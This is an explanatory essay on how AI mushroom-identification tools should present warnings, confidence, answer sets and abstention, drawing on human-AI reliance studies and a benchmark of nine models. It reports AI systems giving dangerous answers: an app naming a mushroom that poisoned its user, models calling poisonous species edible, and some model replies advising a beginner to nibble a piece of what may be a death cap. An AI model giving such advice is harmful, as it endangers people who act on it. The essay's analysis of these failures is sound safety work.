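A warning should be specific to the case, because one that accompanies every answer can't indicate which answer is dangerous. The best experimental support comes from Wiczorek and Manzey's likelihood alarms, which varied with the evidence. Vicente and Matute used the same warning for every picture, so their results show that a general warning can help a little, but not how much more a specific one would help.

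Showing the warning before the answer also seems sensible. People tend to anchor on the first answer they get, so a forager who has already read "shaggy ink cap" may have decided to eat the mushroom before the warning appears. But all the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments came first, so the experiments didn't test whether the order matters. In a study by Vered and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute cite, people followed an AI's incorrect recommendations even though they knew its advice was sometimes wrong.

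The case for making warnings rare comes mostly from evidence about alarms. It is fairly strong for people who are busy and can't easily check, and weaker for experts like the air traffic controllers. For disclaimers it is mainly an extrapolation. Vicente and Matute showed their disclaimer once, at the start of a task of about 15 minutes, which is very different from showing a user the same line of text a hundred times. OHS Online's *Why Warnings Fail* (2004) advises keeping warnings as short as the audience allows, since people are unlikely to read long ones, and points out that the capital letters meant to attract attention make a warning harder to read.

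Even when people read and believe a warning, obeying it may mean giving up something they want. OHS Online notes that obeying will probably get in the way of the user's goal, so the user weighs that loss against the danger. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, describes a library that banned phone calls but made the rule easy to obey by setting aside a small room for them on each floor. The website gives no figures on whether people complied. It also argues that warnings that succeed in the laboratory often fail in real life, especially when the hazard isn't obvious. A deadly mushroom that looks edible is one such hazard.

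A warning can fail even when a safer action is available. Vicente and Matute's participants could look at the cells in a second or two, but in the third experiment the warned group still followed the AI on about a third of the pictures it got wrong. The safer action takes a forager more effort, so the warning should at least say exactly what to do. Before giving any name, Doubao could have told its user that a poisonous mushroom common on lawns looks like the one in the picture, and that only an expert with the whole specimen could rule it out. It could then have given contact details for a nearby expert, or suggested buying shaggy ink caps from a shop.

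## How and when to show confidence

A good warning can help someone identify a single mushroom safely. People who use a recognition system regularly also need to know which of its answers to check, since checking every one would defeat the system's purpose. A confidence display is anything on the screen that indicates how far to rely on an answer. It should distinguish the answers a particular user should follow in a particular case from those the user should check.

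Suppose an app names 1,000 mushrooms and gets 50 wrong. Its overall accuracy doesn't show which names are wrong. But a display could colour 800 names green and 200 amber, with 4 of the errors among the green names and 46 among the amber. A user could then catch as many as 46 of the errors by checking only the amber names, a fifth of the total.

One in 200 names shown in green is still wrong. If every error were a poisonous mushroom, that rate would be acceptable for a user who considers eating one 100 times as bad as throwing away an edible mushroom, but 5,000 times too high for a user who considers it a million times as bad.

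### Six ways to display one identification

In the earlier example, a network gave jizong a score of 0.80, a deadly amanita 0.18 and oyster mushroom 0.02. A designer could present that result in at least six ways.

| Display | What the forager might see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Jizong, 80% | What else it could be |
| Word or colour band | Jizong, probable (amber) | Where the designer put the boundaries |
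| Ranked list | Jizong, deadly amanita, oyster mushroom | How likely each one is |
| Answer set | Jizong or deadly amanita | Which is likelier |
| Explanation | Jizong, with the cap highlighted | Whether an amanita's cap looks the same |
| Track record | Jizong; right on 62% of similar photographs | What the other 38% were |

Only the ranked list and the answer set include the amanita, the possibility the forager most needs to know about. The track record, however, comes from cases in which someone later found out the truth. With enough similar cases, it can show that a network's own scores are too high.

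Verbal statements of confidence are easy to read, but their effect depends on their phrasing. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a language model's wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase did. It also cites evidence that ordered levels of uncertainty can calibrate behaviour better than other formats. The experiments below each compare only a few of the six displays, on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank all six.

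### Confidence that changes from case to case

Some of the best evidence comes from pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

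The pilots who saw the changing confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from correcting mistakes in time. A forager can't undo eating something, so a confidence display can help only before the forager eats.

Pilots also react differently to a description and an instruction. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated approaches with a status display (a description), a command display (an instruction) or no aid. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those without an aid, especially with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions. So a wrong "safe to eat" is probably more dangerous than a wrong "jizong", even at the same stated confidence.

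Showing people an AI's confidence can improve their trust calibration without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions and could then switch to the AI's. Half of the workers saw how many times out of ten the AI was right on similar people. Workers who didn't see this switched about equally often at every confidence level. Those who did see it switched more often than the others when the AI's confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

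The likely reason is that the workers' own judgment was no better than the AI's, even when the AI was unsure. There were only two possible answers, so a worker who overrode the AI in those cases replaced its accuracy with their own. The workers were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The study had only nine people for each combination of conditions, so it could also have missed a modest improvement.

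The "out of ten" format also hides large differences in the risk of an irreversible error. Both 96% and 99.99% round to ten out of ten, although the first leaves 400 times as much risk as the second.

A larger experiment on a similar task did find a benefit. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) divided 272 people into five groups and asked them to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

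| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in the case | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they slightly exceeded the AI's 80% accuracy. People in this experiment were almost as accurate as the AI when working alone, which may explain why they could use information about its uncertainty when Zhang's workers couldn't.

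In the study by Behzad and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence or its track record did not significantly change how often people followed its wrong answers overall. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that it was overconfident in four and suitably unsure in the other four. Compared with seeing only the AI's answer, also seeing its confidence multiplied the odds that people followed an overconfident error by about 2.8, and the odds for the other errors by about 0.6. The track record had similar effects (1.9 and 0.55). The opposing effects roughly cancelled out, and the improvement came from people following right answers more often.

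That is a good result when all errors are equally harmful, but a bad one for a forager, who gains a few edible mushrooms and becomes more likely to eat a death cap that scored 0.99. A well-calibrated system would make fewer overconfident errors than these researchers selected, but as the earlier example of 10,000 photographs showed, those few could include every death cap.

### Do people respond to better-calibrated scores?

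*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act differently when a system's confidence scores are corrected to match its accuracy more closely. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. Correction reduced the average gap between score and accuracy from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But the correction had no clear effect on how much people trusted the system or how closely their actions followed its predictions.

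Score calibration may still be useful despite this finding. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and actions, and their correction method never reverses the order of the scores. Someone who is more inclined to cancel as the score rises will therefore produce much the same correlation before and after the correction. That correlation doesn't show whether people cancel at the right probability, which is what matters to anyone using a threshold.

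Nizri and colleagues did raise the correlation by adjusting the calibrated scores again. They used prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are. The adjusted display shows a number chosen to feel like the true one. With their setting, a stated 99% feels like about 95%, so a display would need to show 99.9% to make people feel 99% sure.

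Showing 99.9% confidence when the true figure is 99% might help someone plan a picnic. But a forager who took the 99.9% literally would think the chance of poison was one in 1,000 when it was one in 100. When an error can't be undone, the display should show the true figure, even if people respond to it imperfectly.

### How people use answer sets

A conformal answer set, explained in an earlier section, includes more answers when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such sets in a preregistered trial, meaning the researchers published their plan beforehand. The 450 participants named objects they had seen for 0.22 seconds, identified emotions in online comments or classified names in sentences. Some worked alone, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers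 designed both kinds of help to include the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. But the model's top-ranked answer was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better on that task by copying it. They couldn't tell which answer that was, because the display didn't show which one the model ranked highest.

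The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. This is worrying when errors cannot be undone, because a single name looks certain, while the guaranteed hit rate is an average over sets of every size. On several kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people with sets tended to do worse than people working alone. The same could easily happen with a rare deadly mushroom.

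Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the correct answer (for objects, 95% of the time against a stated 94%). Someone can reject the set at the right rate but in the wrong cases, so this apparent calibration doesn't show that participants knew when to trust it.

Conformal sets did less well in another large online experiment. Zhang, Kamali and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* that on easy images, the sets were no better than showing the top answer or several top answers, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small, but the guarantee may fail on those images.

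*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't settle how a person should use a prediction set, since the set gives no probabilities for the answers in it. Sets are best suited to someone who wants to make the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. A cook is close to that position and can simply discard a mushroom if any species in the set is poisonous, though a set containing only edible species doesn't make the mushroom safe to eat. A doctor choosing between two risky treatments can't follow such a rule and needs the probabilities as well.

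### Does more information lead to better decisions?

Explaining a system's answer may not help people judge whether it is right. A common kind of explanation shows how much each feature of the case pushed the system towards its answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this kind with nine further workers, using coloured bars for features such as age and occupation. The bars did not help the workers distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and accuracy fell slightly, if anything. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but other studies had similar results.

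In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% accurate after seeing the explanation, although their confidence rose. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants. Still, rising confidence without rising accuracy is a bad sign if people act on their confidence.

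*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated why explanations can backfire. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had manipulated to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features had influenced the AI's estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the result.

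People who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible. People who held either of these beliefs were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the AI. But among people with similar beliefs about its competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage scrutiny, but also encourage trust and a shift of responsibility to the AI, and that these effects can outweigh the added scrutiny.

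The theory is plausible, and Skitka's flight-simulator study found a similar link among students between handing over responsibility and following wrong instructions. But Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw an explanation, so the links between people's beliefs and their mistakes could have other causes. Their published correlations imply that, over 12 cars, people who saw explanations abandoned on average about 0.3 more right answers than people who didn't. A difference that small could be due to chance.

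More detailed uncertainty information can also discourage people from checking other sources. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word.

| Uncertainty shown for | Final answers correct | Agreed with the chatbot |
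|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Each step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the chatbot more, though a designer might expect the opposite. People who saw the step-by-step version opened the chatbot's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. The displays looked different (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), so the amount of detail may not be the cause. But less outside checking is a serious drawback, because only an outside check can catch an error the system is confident about.

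More information improves decisions only when it differs between right and wrong answers and the user can act on the difference. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, showing the AI's overall accuracy added almost nothing, while showing a figure for each case helped. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to check the answer.

### Before the decision, afterwards or on request

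A designer can also change when advice appears. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first or to ask for advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021 on choices about nutrition. According to *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but Buçinca's team reported their results combined, so it is unclear how well each design worked.

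Kokje and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. They knew the AI could be wrong but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict immediately on half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it on the other half. They asked for it only 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People followed the verdict more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but made more errors on pairs the AI got right.

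In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, but sometimes saw a similarity score only if they asked for it. They asked on 12.0% of the pairs the AI had right and 19.9% of those it had wrong, so their doubts were somewhat informative. But the AI was right on about 88% of the pairs for which they asked for the score. People who asked were less likely to follow the AI, and their accuracy fell, mainly because they rejected correct verdicts. The score did not improve overall accuracy, whether it appeared immediately or on request.

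In the third experiment, 86 people worked in three ways: alone, with the AI's verdict shown immediately, or answering first and seeing the verdict only if it disagreed with their answer. Both kinds of help made them more accurate than working alone, and the two did not differ significantly. The table converts the results to errors per 1,000 pairs.

| | Immediate verdict | Verdict only on disagreement |
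|---|---|---|
| Person rejected a correct verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Person accepted a wrong verdict they saw | 21 | 9 |
| Person made the AI's mistake unprompted and saw no verdict | – | 19 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues count the second row as over-reliance, which more than halved. But the number of times the person and the AI ended up making the same mistake rose from 21 to 28. Participants knew they would see a verdict only if the AI disagreed, so when they saw none, they knew it agreed. The Wuhan family, who already believed they had picked jizong, would have received no prompt from such a system either.

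When people saw that the AI disagreed with them, they used the disagreement fairly well. They gave up a wrong answer 59% of the time when the AI was right, and a right answer only 16% of the time when the AI was wrong. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. Their first two experiments support the claim about rejecting correct advice better than the third does, in which people rejected fewer correct verdicts as a share of all pairs.

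Delayed advice did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three experiments. The participants weren't professional face examiners. Each block of 40 pairs had only three wrong verdicts, so the results for wrong advice are imprecise. The main figures also combine false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests, with missed matches.

### One mushroom or hundreds of scans

Like Zhang's workers, a novice with one mushroom probably has no better answer when the app is unsure. The novice also can't learn from experience what 80% confidence means, whereas Zhang, Behzad and Cresswell gave their participants practice and told them after each case whether they had been right. None of these experiments tested a beginner making a single decision that couldn't be undone.

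It is safest to assume that a novice will misread a percentage. The app should name every dangerous species that the photograph can't rule out, and state which feature of the whole mushroom would identify each one. It shouldn't turn green when its confidence is high, because a novice can't tell an overconfident error from a correct answer. Asking novices for their own answer first is unlikely to help much if they have no good basis for one.

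An expert who reads hundreds of scans has independent knowledge and limited time. McGuirl and Sarter's results support showing such an expert a confidence level for each case, so that they can give more attention to the doubtful ones. However, they may then stop looking carefully at the rest. Checking a random sample of high-confidence answers would gradually reveal whether those answers were becoming less reliable, but it would miss most of the individual mistakes. In the example of 800 green names with four errors, someone who checked 40 of them would have only about a one in five chance of finding an error.

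Recording an independent answer before seeing the system's takes time on every case, so it makes most sense where a wrong answer leads to something permanent, such as surgery. Kokje and colleagues favour delayed advice in high-risk work such as healthcare and passport control, and immediate advice where speed matters. They add that if a system is far more accurate than its users, rejecting its correct answers may be the bigger problem. Once the expert has recorded an answer, the system should show its own, even when the two agree, along with any dangerous alternatives it couldn't rule out. Otherwise the expert will see those alternatives only when they already disagree with the system.

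## When the system should give no answer

A system can also abstain, which means giving no identification for a case. Deferral is abstention that hands the case to a named person or a further test. A forager who gets no answer has to throw the mushroom away or take up an expert's time. Whether to abstain depends on how that loss compares with the expected loss from giving the best available answer.

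### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the comparison in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on bank cheques. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, and a machine that guessed could misread a sum. Chow treated rejection as one more decision with its own penalty. Each kind of mistake could have its own penalty too, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel.

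Let P(j) be the probability that the true category is j, cost(k, j) the harm of answering k when the truth is j, and d the harm of giving no answer.

expected cost of answer k = sum over all categories j of P(j) × cost(k, j)

Chow's rule is to abstain if even the lowest of these expected losses is greater than d. A policy's total expected loss is the sum of its expected losses in each case, so a system that always takes the option with the lowest expected loss has the lowest total. This assumes that the probabilities are right and that one decision doesn't affect the next.

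If correct answers cost nothing and every error costs 1, the expected cost of naming the likeliest category is 1 minus its probability, and the rule becomes

abstain if the highest probability is below 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the system answers only when the probability is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision. The system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, which is easier than getting every probability right. The penalty for abstaining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, giving no answer about a snake that has just bitten someone is much worse than giving no answer about a mushroom in a basket.

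The app faces the same choice as the earlier forager who could eat, discard or ask an expert. With the two errors again costing 100 and 1, a trip to an expert costing 0.3 and a probability p that the mushroom is edible, its options cost:

- Say "edible": (1 − p) × 100
- Say "poisonous": p × 1
- Give no answer: 0.3

Answering "edible" has the lowest expected loss when p is above 99.7% (1 − 0.3/100), and answering "poisonous" does when p is below 30%. The app should abstain when p is between these two values.

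| Chance that it is edible | Cost of "edible" | Cost of "poisonous" | Cost of no answer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.3 | "Edible" |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.3 | No answer |
| 82% | 18 | 0.82 | 0.3 | No answer |
| 20% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.3 | "Poisonous" |

A forager without an expert should discard the 82% mushroom. If the penalty for calling a poisonous mushroom edible is a million instead of 100, the app needs a probability above 99.99997% to say "edible". In practice it would never say "edible", and could only say "poisonous" or give no answer.

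### Fewer answers, fewer errors

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers. A designer can usually lower the error rate among answered cases by accepting lower coverage, as in this invented example of 1,000 photographs.

| Score needed for an answer | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 150 | 15% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 64 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 15 | 3% |
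| 0.99 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold to 0.70 prevents 86 errors and withholds 114 correct names, which is worthwhile. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 prevents only 14 more errors and withholds 286 more correct names, about 20 for each error. Chow's 1970 paper proved that when the probabilities are right, preventing each further error always requires withholding more correct answers as the threshold rises. Among answers right at the threshold, one in ten is wrong at 0.90 and one in a hundred at 0.99.

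Weighing an abstention against an error can be hard, particularly when errors cause deaths and abstaining wastes an afternoon. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's approach, which assigns a loss to abstaining, with two that don't. A designer can cap the average loss among answered cases and then answer as many as possible, or set a minimum coverage (the share of cases answered) and then make that average loss as low as possible. The paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer when the expected loss of the best answer is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above. Cases exactly at the cutoff may need to be decided at random. A hospital that can review only 100 scans a day can therefore start from that limit, but its choice still implies how much worse it considers an error than an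 abstention, and it would be wise to work that out.

### Systems that learn whom to ask

An engineer can add Chow's rule to a finished network or train a system to abstain. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes two ways to train one. Engineers can train the network first and then a separate part that decides when to abstain, which lets them use a standard network, or they can train both together. But they usually have to retrain the part that abstains if the penalty for abstaining changes.

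Unlike either of these methods, learning to defer takes into account whether the person who receives the case will do any better than the system. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced a framework in 2018 that compares the system's confidence with the human's, and Mozannar and Sontag gave the training a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. Suppose an expert has time to examine only half of these 200 mushrooms.

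| | System would get right | Expert would get right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 boletes | 70 | 95 |
| 100 webcaps | 60 | 55 |

If the system uses only its own confidence to decide which cases to refer, it sends the webcaps to the expert, and together they get 125 right (70 boletes and 55 webcaps). If it also models the expert's accuracy, it sends the boletes instead, and the total rises to 155 (95 boletes and 60 webcaps).

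Deferring to an expert only when the expert is more likely to be right works much better on average, but the software now names webcaps, some of which are deadly, with 60% accuracy because the expert would do even worse. Deferral only determines whether the software or the expert makes the guess. When errors are irreversible, the system therefore also needs an option to report that nobody should name the mushroom from a photograph.

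Learning to defer also needs records of the experts' past answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis doesn't cover missing expert answers or changes in how experts behave. It also lists unclear accountability among the risks, since a model and a human share the decision.

### What abstention can't repair

A system that abstains when its score is low is only as reliable as the score. If it gives a death cap a score of 0.99 for "jizong", it will answer at almost any threshold. It may also give a wrong name a high score when the species was not in its training data.

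Chow proved that engineers can calculate a system's error rate from how many cases it rejects at each threshold, without knowing any of the correct answers. Two years later, Fukunaga and Kessell tested this calculation in another paper reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. They simulated systems that had to estimate probabilities from limited samples, and the calculation badly underestimated the errors. A company that judges its app's safety by how rarely the app withholds an answer risks underestimating its errors in the same way.

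Abstention can also help some groups much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested systems on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts. On all five, average accuracy rose as the systems answered fewer cases, but the group on which each system did worst often gained less or nothing. In a test with pairs of sentences, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. When a system sorted photographs of celebrities by hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as it answered fewer cases.

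The medical example is more worrying. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network trained to find the fluid can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. Letting the network abstain did not reliably make its remaining answers more accurate for these patients.

The system can be more confident when it is wrong about a group than when it is right. Suppose it sees 100 photographs of an amanita that resembles jizong. It names 40 correctly, mostly with low scores, and calls 60 "jizong", mostly with high scores. A stricter threshold might withhold 35 of the correct names and only 15 of the wrong ones. Dangerous errors would fall from 60 to 45, and a stricter threshold can never add any. But accuracy among the remaining answers would also fall, from 40% to 10%, so they would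 deserve less trust than before, even if the average accuracy over all species suggests they deserve more.

Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained networks to do as well as possible on whichever group was worst off, abstention improved accuracy in the worst group on all five datasets. This training requires knowing each example's group. For mushrooms that is easy if the groups are species, but harder if they are something like "specimens with the stem cut off".

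People can also become less accurate as they review more of the cases a system refers to them. Chow's proof treats each case separately, but an expert who has just examined 50 difficult scans may be too tired to judge the next one well. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that tracks the expert's workload and assumes that accuracy rises with practice and then falls with fatigue. Earlier systems assumed that it stayed the same.

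The mix of deferred cases may also matter. If a system mostly defers one category, the expert sees far more of it than usual. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this on 226 people, who made about 150 judgements each, and concluded that a skewed selection may change people's accuracy and risks making the team worse. A system trained on experts' performance with an ordinary mix of cases could therefore misjudge how well they will handle the cases it defers.

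### Should people know that the system gave up?

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied what to tell the person who receives a deferred case. Their system looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. It deferred about 1% of them, which would cut the human work from roughly 302 hours a month to 3. The 198 participants, recruited online, each judged 80 deferred photographs. For each photograph, they learned that the system had deferred, what it had guessed, both, or neither.

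| Correct judgements | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the system deferred | 58.4% | About 56% |
| Told that the system deferred | 61.9% | About 59% |

The figures for "guess shown" follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew the system had deferred but not what it had guessed. Bondi and colleagues suspect that these people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture, though the experiment didn't measure effort.

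Seeing only the system's guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People and the system tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. When the system was right, most people already agreed with it and had little to gain, but when it was wrong, they were unsure and easier to mislead.

Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the system's guess was right exactly half the time, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If right guesses helped and wrong guesses hurt as much as they did in the experiment, showing the guess for all deferred photographs would cause a loss of about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Showing it would help once the system was right on more than 63% of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hiding the guess is always best. The researchers also doubt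 that their result will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts who took the same test did better when they knew that the system had deferred, but their results otherwise followed a somewhat different pattern.

Telling people about the deferral still seems sensible, because it is true, takes almost no effort and warns them that the case is hard. But handing a case to a person does not make the answer safe, since even in the best condition people were wrong on 38% of the photographs, compared with 50% expected from tossing a coin.

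### Alternatives to a full answer

A system that can't identify a mushroom's species may still be able to give a coarser answer, such as its genus, the group of related species to which it belongs. A genus is more likely to be right than any one species in it, but it helps only if the user can decide what to do without knowing the species. "Amanita" is a good reason not to eat a mushroom, though some amanitas are edible. A genus that includes both edible and poisonous species can't show that a mushroom is safe to eat.

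Asking for more evidence is often better, because the photograph may not show the features needed to identify the mushroom. Quesma, a software company that publishes tests of AI models on its blog, cites advice from a Californian project on iNaturalist, a site for recording nature, to take at least three photographs: the mushroom in its surroundings, the cap, and the stem with the gills. If the mushroom might be an amanita, the app should also ask for a photograph of the base of the stem, dug up whole. If the forager has cut the stem and left the base in the ground, the app should not answer.

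A blanket rule forbids a kind of identification however high the score. For example, when OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read images in 2023, it had trained the model to refuse to name people from their faces. Chow's rule is meant to prevent errors, whereas this refusal also prevents harm from correct answers. A stalker who photographs a stranger is more dangerous with the right name than with a wrong one, so greater accuracy would not remove the reason for refusing. With mushrooms, the harm comes from mistakes, so a blanket rule makes sense only if no achievable score is high enough.

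### Nine chatbots and 19 poisonous species

In September 2026, Quesma tested nine AI models on photographs from the FungiTastic collection. In the first test, each model had to give the five most likely Latin names for each of 1,040 photographs of 55 species, and could not express doubt or add warnings. In the second, the models were asked about 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and could answer freely, including by holding back a name.

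| | Forced: first name correct | Free: correct name | Asked for more evidence when right | Asked for more evidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 64% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54% | 32% | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 49% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 47% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 28% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 42% | 74% | 91% |
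| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 34% | 51% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 17% | 31% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30% | 26% | 67% | 95% |

The first two columns cover different photographs, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much each model held back. Quesma reports that most models named about as many poisonous species correctly in both formats, but that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 named fewer correctly when they could answer freely. Its starting figure for Astra is 54%, the same as Astra's score on all 1,040 photographs, so Astra's drop may come partly from comparing two different sets of photographs.

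Quesma concluded that Gemini was best at recognising mushrooms but that Astra was wiser, because it always asked for more evidence when it was wrong. But Astra also asked 88% of the time when it was right, so its requests are a poor guide to whether its guess is good. We can count only replies without such a request as answers and treat the rest as abstentions. If every reply without the correct species counts as wrong, Gemini gave about 180 answers, of which about 25 were wrong (14%). Astra gave only about 14, and GLM-5.3 Flash about 50, with at most one error each. By this measure GLM did better than Astra, and it cost far less to run. Fourteen answers are too few to show that Astra is safe, since a model that is wrong one time in ten would make no errors in 14 answers about a quarter of the time.

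Only one of the 3,240 free replies contained a dangerous mistake with no warning, when Gemini identified a deadly brown roll-rim as a shiitake. Most of the other mistakes came with advice not to eat the mushroom. A reply that names an edible species is still an answer, even with a warning. The warning is better than nothing, but the poisoned Doubao user was also advised not to eat the mushroom.

One of Quesma's examples, which it admits picking for effect, is a death cap photographed from above. Six of the nine models suggested an edible species, with a warning. Two gave only a genus, Russula (the brittlegills), but the death cap is an amanita, so a coarser answer can be just as wrong as a precise one. The remaining model's response stated that nobody could safely identify the mushroom from this picture, listed the death cap first among the possibilities and included a question about the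 cup at the base. Several of the other responses included a suggestion to nibble a piece and spit it out, which is terrible advice for a beginner who may be holding a death cap.

In Quesma's earlier test with forced answers, the model Muse Spark 1.2 rarely called poisonous mushrooms edible, but only because it often declined to guess. An error rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of cases the model answered.

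One company ran these tests, and newer models have come out since. The photographs are public, so some models may have been trained on them. Quesma also asked what the mushroom was, not whether it was safe to eat, and a model might be more careful if the prompt said that someone planned to eat it.

### Should a tool ever call a wild mushroom edible?

The case for a blanket rule goes like this:

1. Some people will eat a wild mushroom because a tool called it edible.
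2. Poisoning can kill, and losing a mushroom costs very little, so a tool should call a mushroom edible only if the chance of error is extremely small.
3. No tool that works from ordinary photographs can show that its chance of error is that small.
4. The tool can't reliably tell who is going to eat the mushroom.
5. Refusing to call mushrooms edible does not cause more harm than it prevents.
6. Therefore such a tool should never call a wild mushroom edible.

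The first premise is documented in Wuhan and in France. The second follows from the earlier threshold for eating. The third has strong support. In Quesma's earlier test, even the leading models called about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. Across the models tested, 17% of the answers for death caps named an edible species, as did 49% of those for the fool's funnel, which is also deadly. Better models may reduce these figures a lot, but they can't detect a cup that is still in the ground.

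The fourth premise is weaker because an app can ask users whether they might eat the mushroom. Most people would probably answer honestly, though someone who is only curious in the woods may decide to eat it at home. The argument still holds without this premise if the rule applies only to people who say they might eat the mushroom, but the rule then protects fewer people.

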